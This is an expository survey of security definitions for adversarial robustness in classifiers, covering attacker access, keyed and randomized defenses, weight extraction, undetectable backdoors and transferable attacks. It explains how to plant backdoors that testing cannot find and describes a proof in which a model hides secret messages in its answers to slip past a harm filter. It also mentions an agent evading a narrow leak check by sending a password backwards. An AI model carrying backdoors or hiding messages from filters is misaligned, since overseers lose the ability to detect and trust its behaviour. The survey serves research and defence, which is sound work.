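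Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better distance, one aligned with human judgment, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. With such a distance and one labeled example of each class, one could correctly label any new input by finding the nearest example.

A security game, however, requires only that no input within the budget has a different true label. Any distance measure meets this requirement if the budget is small enough, but a very small budget excludes most of the changes that people would overlook.

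### Whether attackers make small changes

Gilmer and colleagues made the more basic objection that real attackers seldom have any reason to keep their changes small. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Malware writers can change their code however they like as long as it still works. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an unnoticeable change and did not find one.

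They also pointed out that many defenses against small changes increase the error on unmodified inputs, which makes it easier for an attacker to succeed without changing anything. They advised starting from a real system and its likely attackers, or else giving a reason other than security for studying small changes.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the coauthors, disagreed in part, and the paper includes his argument that what matters for security is how easily attackers can find and repeat an error, and that some small changes are very predictable. A defender should therefore weigh accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison, a robustly trained classifier was better than an ordinary one only if attackers using small changes were present at least 7.1% of the time.

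In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues accepted that the small-change game is very limited and does not match real threats. They defended it because it is precise, and because a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too, since an attacker who may do anything can also make small changes. This argument is good when the budget is small, but it fails for budgets as large as 0.4 on handwritten digits, where a classifier that always agreed with people would do badly.

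Another response was to replace the distance measure with human judgment. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles. Attackers see the classifier's code and weights and may submit any image. An attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the image clearly shows one of the two and the classifier confidently answers the other. The classifier may abstain on attackers' images, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. The first classifier to go 90 days without a successful attack would win half the prize money.

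This is the error-region condition restricted to images that people find obvious, and it avoids both problems with using distance. But people have to look at every attack, so the proposed rules limit each team to ten submissions a day and let defenders appeal the judges' decisions.

### Choosing the distance after training

No single distance captures every change that people may overlook, such as a slight rotation, a small shift or a few altered pixels. A defender may therefore have to train a classifier before knowing which distance will limit the attacker. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task in which this uncertainty makes robust classification much harder.

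In a simplified version, each input is three ciphertexts that encrypt the same label, 0 or 1, under three different keys. Each possible distance protects two of the three positions by making any change there exceed the budget, so the attacker may replace only the ciphertext in the remaining position. The defender knows all three keys, but each key is enormous and the classifier should be small.

If the defender knows the distance in advance, the classifier needs only one key, for a protected position. It decrypts the ciphertext at that position and is always right. If the defender must store one key without knowing the distance, the attacker can find out by trial which key it is and choose the distance that leaves that key's position unprotected. The attacker then puts an encryption of the opposite label there. The classifier cannot read the other two ciphertexts, so it gives the wrong answer.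 A classifier with all three keys can take a majority vote and is robust under every distance, but it is three times as large.

The full construction has n positions and keys of ℓ bits each, and every distance protects more than half of the positions. The attacker learns which keys the classifier relies on by flipping the encrypted label in one position at a time and measuring whether the accuracy changes. The encryption scheme makes a key useless unless the classifier has essentially all of it, and random keys cannot be compressed, so a classifier with room for k keys can rely on at most k positions. The attacker then picks a distance that leaves those positions unprotected.

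With a known distance, a classifier of about ℓ bits is robust. With a distance chosen after training, an efficient attacker can fool every efficient classifier of less than about nℓ/2 bits. The proof relies on standard hardness assumptions from public-key cryptography. Döttling and colleagues give an example with 10,000 positions and keys of 10^10 bits, in which they apply the bound for n/4 keys. The classifier must then grow from 10^10 to 2.5 × 10^13 bits, or 2,500 times the size. (They print 2.5 × 10^12, which does not match their formula and is probably a slip.)

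The true labels in this task are unambiguous, since most of the ciphertexts are always intact and anyone with all the keys can read them. The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing the distance. The task is artificial and the result depends on limiting the classifier's size, so it does not show that the same is true of photographs. But it rules out a general method for turning small classifiers, each robust under one distance, into a small classifier robust under all of them. A security definition should therefore state the distance, or the whole set of distances, before the challenger trains the classifier.

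### Who can check a win

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor proposed classifying cryptographic assumptions by how hard it would be to refute a false one through a public challenge. The game of Garg and colleagues is falsifiable in this sense, but a game with a different winning condition may not be.

The challenger only has to run the classifier twice to check for a changed output. The original-label condition also needs c(x), which the challenger already has. Garg and colleagues note that a program can even pick the label first and then generate a picture to match. But the error-region and strict conditions require labeling a picture that someone else has altered, and knowing the labels of the pictures it makes does not enable the program to do that.

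If an efficient public program could compute the true label of any altered picture, the defender could use it as the classifier and never make a mistake. An efficient public check for the error-region condition therefore exists only for tasks that are already solved. A challenger with secret information can avoid this problem, as in the task of Döttling and colleagues, where the challenger holds all the keys, but nobody has a key that reveals the true label of a photograph.

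In a contest, people can judge success instead of a program. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, all the participants gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so human judgment can be quite reliable on easy pictures. But a person cannot be a step in an efficient algorithm, and some reductions have to check whether the attacker has won. In the proof for the masked encryption scheme, for example, the distinguisher compares the attacker's guess with the right answer and bases its output on the result.

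A proof may still be possible without an efficient way to check whether an attack succeeded. Naor considers it interesting to prove that a security requirement nobody can efficiently falsify follows from an assumption that can be efficiently falsified. The signature construction is an example if we replace its winning condition with the error-region condition and let people judge the pictures. An attacker who alters a signed picture still has to forge a signature to get any label from the classifier, and a program can check the forgery. The reduction therefore never needs the altered picture's true label, and the attacker's chance of winning still exceeds the clean error by at most a negligible amount.

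### Harm as a winning condition

With a language model, the attacker often writes the whole prompt, so there may be no original input whose label could serve as a reference. That leaves a version of the error-region condition, in which the attacker wins if the answer is wrong for the prompt the model received. In Villa and colleagues' game, the predicate φ decides this.

Their φ covers many kinds of failure. An answer can fail because it is offensive, reveals private data, or tells a student that 13 + 27 = 3.14. To protect confidential information, they add to φ a requirement that the answer contain none, and they acknowledge that recognizing such information is another classification problem. Their theorem about combining two components holds for whatever predicates the designer supplies, so it doesn't help decide whether a particular answer is harmful.

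Villa and colleagues also discuss an earlier impossibility theorem about filters that try to block a model's harmful answers. The theorem assumes a judge of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, because a program that could easily recognize harm would already be a filter. The proof constructs a model that hides secret messages in its answers, and a judge that counts an answer as harmful if it contains one. An efficient filter cannot detect the messages, so it lets the answers through. Villa and colleagues object that this model fails their completeness requirement, because it can give harmful answers to innocent prompts. The theorem also relies on a definition of harm designed for the proof, so it does not settle whether a filter could recognize instructions for making a weapon.

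A designer can make the game checkable by choosing a much narrower φ. Suppose an AI agent has access to a password, and φ is violated only if the agent sends that exact string to an outside address. A program can then check for a win by searching the outgoing messages, which is as easy as checking a forged signature. But an agent that sent the password backwards would leak it without violating φ.

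## What the attacker may see: weights, queries and secret keys

A security game also has to specify what the attacker knows. Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Carlini and colleagues apply this to classifiers. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense algorithm will stay secret, but they let the defender hide a small amount of information if it meets two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. A fixed random vector added to the network's outputs fails the second condition, because anyone who knows the original output can subtract it from the observed one to recover the vector.

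The weights of a neural network are a poor key by this standard, because replacing them requires retraining the network and every answer to a query reveals something about them.

The signature construction of Garg and colleagues avoids the problem because its classifier holds no secret, only the public verification key. The signing key stays with whoever produces the honest inputs. If both sides shared one secret key instead, the construction would still resist attackers who can only query the classifier, but anyone who stole a copy of it could use the key to authenticate altered inputs. Photographs don't come with signatures, so researchers who want a key for an image classifier have usually put it in the classifier.

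### White-box access, black-box access and the cases between

A white-box attacker sees the classifier's full description, including its architecture, weights and any input preprocessing. A black-box attacker submits inputs and sees outputs. A precise black-box claim must also specify whether the attacker sees scores or only the predicted label, how many queries are allowed, whether a query may depend on earlier answers, and whether the attacker has the training data. Because anyone with the full description can answer their own queries, security against white-box attackers implies security against black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

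Work on secret keys often assumes an intermediate level of access, called gray-box. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018), the attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and can see the output for any input, but does not have the key. The paper does not address white-box attackers. In a transfer attack, at the opposite extreme from white-box access, the attacker never queries the target and prepares the altered picture on a different model.

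Any of these attackers becomes a white-box attacker by stealing a copy of the model, since the copy includes any key stored in it. The attacker can also run the copy as often as they like without anyone noticing, so a limit on queries no longer helps.

| Where the secret is | What queries reveal | What white-box access or a stolen copy reveals | How the defender replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key that transforms the input | Labels that depend on the key | The key, if the classifier stores it | Usually by retraining |
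| Coins drawn at each prediction | Their average effect | How the classifier draws them, but not future draws | Every prediction does so |
| A choice made during training | Possibly nothing | Depends on the training method | By retraining |
| The weights | Enough to imitate the classifier, and sometimes the weights themselves | The weights | By retraining |

### Keys that scramble the input

*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) describes a simple keyed defense. The defender divides every image into blocks, applies the same secret permutation to the pixels in each block, and trains the network on the shuffled images. A block of n pixels allows n! permutations. For 16 pixels, this is about 2 × 10^13, or 2^44, and for 35 pixels it exceeds the 2^128 that cryptographers often aim for.

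However, the number of keys is only an upper limit on the work an attacker needs to do. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys, about 2^88, but people solve it by hand by counting letters. With pixel shuffling, a nearly correct key is also nearly as useful as the correct one. If a guessed permutation swaps two pixels, the shuffled picture hardly changes, whereas decrypting with one wrong key bit in a good encryption scheme should produce nonsense.

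To test the defense, the paper models an attacker who knows the design and guesses a key at random. The attacker shuffles a picture with the guessed key, uses the network's scores to alter it, and reverses the shuffle. The attacker does not use the classifier's answers to other pictures.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) uses a key to detect attacks. The defender secretly assigns each class a code vector, and the network computes a vector for every input. If this vector is too far from every class's code, the system treats the input as adversarial. The paper compares the design to a cipher, with a public algorithm and exponentially many possible keys.

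Such arguments show that guessing the key is hard, but the attacker only needs a picture that the classifier gets wrong. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) claims that an attacker without the key gets no useful information about the model. That cannot be true if the attacker may submit pictures, because the classifier's answers give information about the model. The boundary attack, for example, starts with any picture that the classifier mislabels and moves it toward the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. It uses neither the weights nor the key. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, say it takes 10,000 queries or more.

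*Sitatapatra* (2019) embeds keys in the network itself, but acknowledges that an opponent who can observe a protected system's inputs and outputs can still construct adversarial examples. These should not work on a system with a different key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) proposes a detector that monitors the network's internal values, with a key that determines which values it monitors and how. It suggests that a vendor could sell one version to the mass market and another to industry, so that attacks developed on the first would fail on the second. According to *Sitatapatra*, giving each unit of a cheap product its own key would be impractical, so everyone who owns the same version would still be exposed to the same attack. Keys of this kind usefully limit how far an attack spreads, but they do not make it hard to find.

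### A detector with a secret bit for every pixel

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) combines a secret with mathematical guarantees. Its detector first rounds each pixel value to a prime number. A brightness of 0.38, for instance, becomes the integer 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit for that pixel determines whether it is rounded to 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then finds the known images closest to the input, once among the rounded images and once in the classifier's internal representation. A small adversarial change should move the image to the wrong group in the classifier's representation but hardly move its rounded version, and the detector checks for this mismatch.

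On ordinary attacks, the detector distinguished altered from clean images with more than 95% accuracy in 12 of 13 cases. Kaul and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the whole design except the bits. These attackers guessed many bit vectors and looked for changes that kept the mismatch small on average. Detection then fell to between 84% and 90%. As described, the attacks did not use answers from the deployed detector, which might have revealed something about the bits.

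The theorems are about geometry. Their central result is a lower bound on the mismatch that an altered image causes, proportional to

(γ − D)² if γ > D, and 0 otherwise.

Here γ measures how far the altered image's neighbors split into a near group and a far group in the classifier's representation, using distances that also account for labels. D is the diameter of the altered image's neighborhood among the rounded images. The attacker influences γ by choosing the alteration. If γ falls below D, the bound is zero and the theorem gives no protection. Kaul and colleagues argue that the mismatch grows with the size of the change, under assumptions about how the network responds to small changes, and they describe their guarantees as local.

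None of these theorems reduces a hard problem to fooling the detector, or shows that the attacker needs the secret bits. The bits may matter little. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, brightness has 10,000 levels. The largest gap between neighboring primes in that range is 36, so a secret bit changes a pixel by at most 0.0036, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. At that setting, an attacker who knows none of the bits still knows the rounded picture almost exactly.

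### Coins drawn at each prediction

A classifier can also draw fresh random numbers for every prediction, for example to add noise to the picture. Carlini and colleagues accept these numbers as a legitimate secret, since the attacker may know their distribution but cannot know the next draw.

The attacker does not need to know the defense's random draw. A useful classifier has to give the right label for almost every draw, and the attacker looks for a picture that gets the wrong label for most draws. With white-box access, the attacker can simulate the defense by drawing random coins, calculating which pixel changes would help, and averaging the results over many draws. The random part of the average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. If it starts out ten times as large as the useful part, 10,000 draws reduce it to a tenth of the useful part.

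Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme also uses coin tosses, but an attacker cannot defeat it by averaging. Without the key, encryptions of two different messages look alike to an efficient attacker, however many the attacker collects. A randomized classifier is meant to reveal a label, and an attacker can recover that label by averaging its answers.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 defense that randomly transformed the input. Its designers reported that this made a network much more robust, but other researchers overcame the defense by applying the same transformations while computing the attack. This general method is now called expectation over transformation.

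Lucas and colleagues add that drawing new random numbers for each query can make a classifier less secure. If the classifier labels an altered picture correctly with probability p on each query, it labels the picture correctly on all N queries with probability p^N. For p = 0.99, an attacker who submits the picture 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong label. A classifier that reuses the same random numbers gives the picture the same label every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker.

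They then fixed the random numbers in three published defenses to see how much robustness each would lose. Two lost almost none, though one of these, randomized smoothing, had to average over about five noisy copies. The third defense adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. Under attack, it classified 88% of pictures correctly with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it did as well as with fresh noise. The lower figure for one pattern could mean that randomness adds some robustness, or only that randomness hampers the attack used to measure it. Either way, three patterns are far too few to serve as a secret key.

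### Weights as the secret

Companies that offer a classifier online often keep its weights private and return only answers. An attacker can still train a substitute model, either on public data or on inputs that the target classifier has labeled. The attacker has white-box access to the substitute, and pictures that fool it often also fool the target. Shi and colleagues note that such an attack can take from zero to about ten rounds of queries. A limit on queries therefore cannot rule out these attacks, because some need no queries.

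In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) asked whether secrecy helps against transfer attacks. They considered a very small secret, whether the defender has trained the model to resist adversarial examples. They ran nine attacks on 181 models for two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

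Attacks worked better when the attacker's substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, attacks prepared on undefended substitutes reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more on CIFAR-10, and 25 points more on ImageNet, than attacks prepared on the best defended substitute. Against defended targets, defended substitutes worked better, but only by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended substitutes, and Fenaux and colleagues calculate that this could understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73.

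They then compared a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first. They concluded that disclosing only whether a model is defended can sometimes reduce its security. This is a reason to keep that fact secret, but it is only one bit of information. An attacker who may submit two pictures can prepare one on a defended substitute model and the other on an undefended one. The result also fits Kerckhoffs's principle, under which obscurity may help but designers should not depend on it.

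An attacker may even be able to recover the weights from queries. The usual targets are networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, so the boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces and bends where a unit switches on or off. The attacker queries inputs near the boundary to locate many bends, groups those caused by the same unit, and calculates that unit's weights. The attack proceeds one layer at a time.

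*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) traces this research to a 2020 attack that used the network's raw scores and needed exponential time for one step. By 2025, researchers had a polynomial-time method that used only labels. But *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack, and finding an input that switches such a unit off becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

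In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole attack on trained networks using labels alone. Their copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attacker had to know the architecture and be able to submit arbitrary numbers as input, including ones that do not form a realistic picture. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. Practical image classifiers are much larger, so these attacks do not yet threaten them directly.

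If an efficient attacker can recover a model's weights through queries, then black-box access is as good as white-box access, and a theorem that assumes the weights stay hidden gives no guarantee against that attacker. A black-box security claim therefore needs an argument that queries do not reveal too much about the weights.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The attacker can also hold a secret key. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a backdoor key, with which it can change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. Formally, the dishonest trainer produces a classifier h̃ and a key, and a second algorithm uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby x′ that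 h̃ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h.

Their general construction uses a digital signature scheme. The trainer treats each input as three parts: a main part w, a single bit z, and a string σ as long as a signature. The classifier h̃ then works as follows:

- If σ is a valid signature on w and z together, h̃ outputs the label that z selects.
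- Otherwise, h̃ outputs whatever h would.

To use the backdoor, the key holder sets z to the desired answer, signs w and z, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature in bits. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. A 512-bit signature and z would fit into the lowest bits of 513 of them, so at most about 0.3% of the values would change, each by one step out of 255.

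The classifiers h and h̃ differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An efficient tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature. If signatures are unforgeable, every efficient black-box test therefore gives the same result on h̃ as on h, except with negligible probability. If h has no adversarial examples within the budget, h̃ then passes every efficient black-box robustness test that h passes, even though the key holder can change h̃'s answer on every input.

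This is consistent with the definition of computational robustness, because in the game of Garg and colleagues an honest challenger trains the classifier and the attacker has no key. By that standard, h̃ is as secure as h, since an attacker without the key cannot find an input on which they differ, even after reading the code. But h̃ does not have certified robustness, because adversarial examples exist near every input. A definition meant to protect someone who buys a classifier would have to let the attacker train it, or at least receive the trainer's secrets.

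### Backdoors hidden from someone who reads the weights

In the signature construction, anyone who inspects the program may notice that it checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that are undetectable with white-box access, but only for two simple training methods.

In the first, called random Fourier features, the network has one hidden layer of random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes

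φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where g is a vector of random Gaussian weights, b is a random shift, and ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of these units. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector ω and draws each g so that ⟨g, ω⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding ω to an input then shifts the argument of each cosine by an odd multiple of π, which turns φ(x) into approximately −φ(x). Every unit changes sign, so the weighted sum and the label do too.

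Distinguishing these weights from ordinary Gaussian ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The trainer can use the client's own data and follow the prescribed algorithm except for the random draws. The second method, for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, relies on a different assumption.

These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature backdoor. The key holder adds the same ω to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one from the other. Training usually changes a neural network's hidden layers after the initial weights are drawn, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive this. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the labels of poisoned training data alone cannot install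 a hidden key of this strength, so a dishonest trainer needs some control over the randomness or the weights.

In the conference version of their paper, Goldwasser and colleagues add that undetectable backdoors rule out any efficient algorithm that correctly decides whether a classifier is robust. Such an algorithm would accept the honest classifier h and reject its backdoored twin h̃, and so tell them apart. The signature backdoor rules out only algorithms that query the classifier without reading its weights. Ruling out algorithms that read the weights requires a white-box undetectable backdoor for a training method whose honest classifiers are robust. The argument also allows for a cautious certifier that never approves a vulnerable classifier, provided it does not approve any robust classifier that has an undetectable backdoored twin.

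A buyer can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a classifier's output over random noise added to the input limits the effect of small changes to that input, whoever trained the classifier. But the noise has to be much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. A trainer who knows the noise level in advance can also design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

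### Hiding a secret in a public program

Program obfuscation, a cryptographic tool, might let a public classifier contain a secret key. It makes a program's code unintelligible without changing its outputs. In the ideal version, someone with the code can efficiently learn only what they could also learn by querying the program. A stolen copy of an obfuscated classifier would then give an attacker no more than unlimited queries would. For example, the shared-key variant of the signature construction would be safe to publish once obfuscated, because queries alone do not help anyone approve an altered input.

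At best, obfuscation reduces a white-box attacker to a black-box one. It would not protect a classifier that an attacker can already defeat with queries. For example, a keyed image classifier that is vulnerable to the boundary attack would still be vulnerable after obfuscation. The defender would therefore first need a proof of security against any polynomial number of queries.

Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve the ideal version of obfuscation for all programs. Cryptographers have since concentrated on a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. This protects a key if some other program of that size computes the same function without containing the key, but a defender may have no such program. Goldwasser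 and colleagues considered using obfuscation to hide their signature check but concluded that this guarantee is too weak to make the backdoor white-box undetectable. The guarantee does not cover the honest and backdoored classifiers because they give different outputs on signed inputs.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is also far too slow for a program as large as a neural network, although cryptographers have known since about 2020 how to build it from well-studied assumptions, and the constructions run in polynomial time. A defender who wants to keep a key secret today has to run the classifier on a private server or in protected hardware, and the classifier's security then also depends on nobody breaking in.

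## Adaptive attackers and who moves last

A security game must specify the order of moves as well as what the attacker sees. An attacker who moves last can study the finished defense for weaknesses, while a defender who moves last only has to prepare for one known attack. Cryptographic definitions let the attacker move last, but many tests of classifiers have used attacks that existed before the defense did.

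### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In machine learning, an adaptive attack is usually one designed for a particular defense, as in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). But "adaptive" can also describe an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers. An attack can have either property without the other. Someone who has read a defense's code can prepare an image for it without sending any queries. A program that runs the same step-by-step search against every classifier uses earlier answers to choose its queries, but it isn't designed for any particular defense.

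Cryptographers need no special term for an attacker who knows the defense, because they follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume every attacker does. They do distinguish attackers by the queries they can make. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) compares three levels of attack on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. The table adds a rough equivalent of each level for a classifier that contains a secret key.

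| Attack on encryption | What the attacker may do | Equivalent for a keyed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-plaintext | Encrypt any message with the public key | Know the design and draw labeled examples, but get no answers from the classifier |
| Non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext | Also have ciphertexts decrypted, but only before seeing the challenge ciphertext | Query the classifier, but only before seeing the test picture |
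| Adaptive chosen-ciphertext | Continue afterwards, with any ciphertext except the challenge itself | Query the classifier after seeing the test picture too |

"Non-adaptive" here means only that the attacker's queries cannot depend on the challenge. The attacker may still choose each query based on earlier answers.

Bellare and colleagues proved that if any scheme is secure at one level, security at that level does not imply security at the next. Queries after the challenge help an attacker when, for example, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. The attacker flips one bit of the challenge, asks for the decryption of the result, and flips that bit back in the answer to get the secret message. Bellare and colleagues concede that letting someone decrypt everything except the challenge looks artificial, but they reply that protocols for agreeing on session keys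 create this situation. They also cite Daniel Bleichenbacher's discovery that a popular form of RSA encryption was insecure even at the middle level, which caused problems for a popular protocol.

In the game of Garg and colleagues, the attacker may query the classifier after receiving the test input, so it corresponds to the highest level. The boundary attack needs such queries because it moves a mislabeled picture toward the original one. An attacker who had to stop querying before receiving the test input could still use the answers to train a substitute model and attack that later. With white-box access the levels coincide, since the attacker can run the classifier at any time. A black-box security proof should state which queries it covers. For example, the proof by Shi and colleagues for an ensemble of classifiers covers only non-adaptive queries.

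### One defense against every attacker

Say that a defense D withstands an attacker A if A's chance of winning exceeds the permitted risk by at most a negligible amount. Three claims about D and A are easy to confuse:

| Claim | In words |
|---|---|
| Security | There is one D that withstands every efficient A |
| Test result | A particular D withstood A₁, A₂, …, A_k |
| Reversed order | For every efficient A, there is some D that withstands it |

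Suppose there are three defenses and three attacks, and each attack breaks only the defense with the same number. The reversed claim, that every attack fails against some defense, is true, because each attack fails against two. The security claim, that some defense withstands every attack, is false, because an attacker who knows the defense can choose the attack that breaks it. A tester who tries only attacks 2 and 3 on defense 1 will see both fail and may wrongly conclude that the defense is secure.

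*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a case in which only the reversed claim seemed to hold. Carlini changed one line of a published defense's evaluation code and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%. The designers added a component to prevent the attack, and Carlini broke the new version with another one-line change. A third version failed in the same way.

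Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that one working attack refutes a defense, but a defender has to show that no attack works. Boaz Barak made a similar point about cryptography in a Harvard lecture, for which Cakar published notes. Barak said that any attack result is only a lower bound on what is possible, and gave the example of MD5, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Its designer published no reduction, so confidence in it depended on failed attacks. Researchers found a weakness in one component in 1993, two years after MD5's design. By 2004 they could produce two files with the same fingerprint in an hour on a cluster of computers, and by 2006 in a minute on a laptop. The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, used matching fingerprints to forge a Microsoft certificate.

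Randomness can make the order of moves matter less. If the defender in the three-defense example picks a defense at random and keeps the choice secret, every attack succeeds with probability 1/3. An attacker who also chooses at random breaks each defense with probability 1/3, so neither side gains by moving last. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is true of every finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. His minimax theorem seems to turn the reversed claim into the security claim, as long as both sides may randomize. But a random choice among all possible programs might itself need an enormous program. How far the argument works for classifiers depends on how much larger the program has to be.

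### Attacks that transfer to every defender

The transferable attack that Gluch and colleagues define is much stronger than an ordinary transfer attack. It is a single procedure that produces inputs without seeing any model and meets two conditions for every defender up to a stated circuit size:

- **Transferability:** the defender's expected error on these inputs is at least c.
- **Indistinguishability:** the defender flags these inputs at nearly the same rate as natural ones, with a difference of less than s.

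An attacker can typically meet either condition easily, but not both at once. Forwarding natural inputs meets the requirement that nobody can distinguish the attacker's inputs from natural ones, and sending strange inputs can meet the requirement that no small circuit can label them.

If a task has no transferable attack, some defender does well against each attacker, but the defender may differ from one attacker to the next. Gluch and colleagues define an adversarial defense as a single published model and flagging rule that must work against every attacker of the stated size.

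Public-key encryption gives an example of a task with a transferable attack. Each natural input consists of a public key, a random bit y, and an encryption of y under that key. The correct label is the encrypted bit. A learner gets every natural input right by reading the unencrypted copy. The attacker instead sends

(pk, y′, Enc(pk, y)),

where y and y′ are independent random bits. The correct label is still y, but y′ says nothing about it. An efficient defender who labeled these inputs correctly noticeably more than half the time would be breaking the encryption. So would one who noticed that the two bits often disagree. Every efficient defender is therefore wrong about half the time and cannot tell that anything is unusual.

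Głuch and colleagues extend this to any two-label task by attaching a ciphertext to each input and flipping the true label if the ciphertext encrypts a 1. Natural inputs carry an encryption of 0, so their labels stay the same. An attacker can attach an encryption of a random bit, and no efficient defender can tell whether the label has flipped. The earlier paper by Głuch and colleagues had needed fully homomorphic encryption, a more powerful tool that lets anyone compute on encrypted data. It also proved a partial converse, that any task with a transferable attack can be used to build essential parts of an encryption system.

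These tasks show that, if public-key encryption is possible, no general method can defend every learnable task. They are artificial, however, and do not show that a transferable attack exists for photographs.

### Why every learnable classification task has an attack or a defense

Gluch and colleagues prove that the two possibilities cover every learnable task with two labels, if the winning side has enough computing power. Fix a circuit size S, and suppose that a circuit somewhat smaller than √S can learn the task. Then, for every sufficiently long input length, at least one of the following exists:

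- a transferable attack of size about S that works against every defender smaller than about √S
- an adversarial defense of size about S that works against every attacker smaller than about √S

The proof treats the contest as a game in which each side picks one circuit:

1. List all attackers and all defenders of size up to about √S. Both lists are finite. An attacker outputs an input, and a defender answers with a label and a flag.
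2. Give each pair a score, which the defender wants to be high. The score is a weighted sum of the probability that the defender's label is correct and the difference between the defender's flag rates on the attacker's inputs and on natural ones.
3. By the minimax theorem, the game has a value v. The defender can guarantee an expected score of at least v by choosing circuits at random, and the attacker can hold the defender to at most v.
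4. By a 1994 theorem of Richard Lipton and Neal Young, each side can come close to v with an equal mixture of only about √S circuits. Since each circuit has size about √S, the whole mixture has size about √S × √S = S. This is where the quadratic gap comes from.
5. If v is below a certain threshold, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack, because every small defender does badly on both parts of the score.
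6. If v is at or above the threshold, the defender's mixture provides a defense.

The last step is harder because an adversarial defense has to withstand attackers who read the published classifier f, while the attackers on the list never see a model. Gluch and colleagues convert any attacker who reads f into one on the list. The converted attacker draws labeled examples, trains a classifier the same way the defender does, and runs the original attack on it. Training needs only a small circuit, so the converted attacker still fits within the size limit, and the defender's mixture must therefore score well against it too.

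The defender now publishes f and uses the mixture as the secret second procedure in the coin-tossing rule, which checks either the mixture's flags or its disagreements with f. If the mixture scores well, either it detects the attack, which shows up in its flags, or its labels are right, in which case f's mistakes show up as disagreements. So either f makes few mistakes or the flag rate changes.

In 2024, Głuch and colleagues had proved a version with a third possibility, a watermark that lets whoever trained a model detect copies of it. Gluch and colleagues show that this proof also implies a choice between attack and defense, but with much weaker guarantees. They compare the two proofs at two settings:

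| Proof | Attack: defenders' error, at least | Attack: difference in flag rates, below | Defense: error under attack, below | Defense: difference in flag rates, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first setting | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.0005 |
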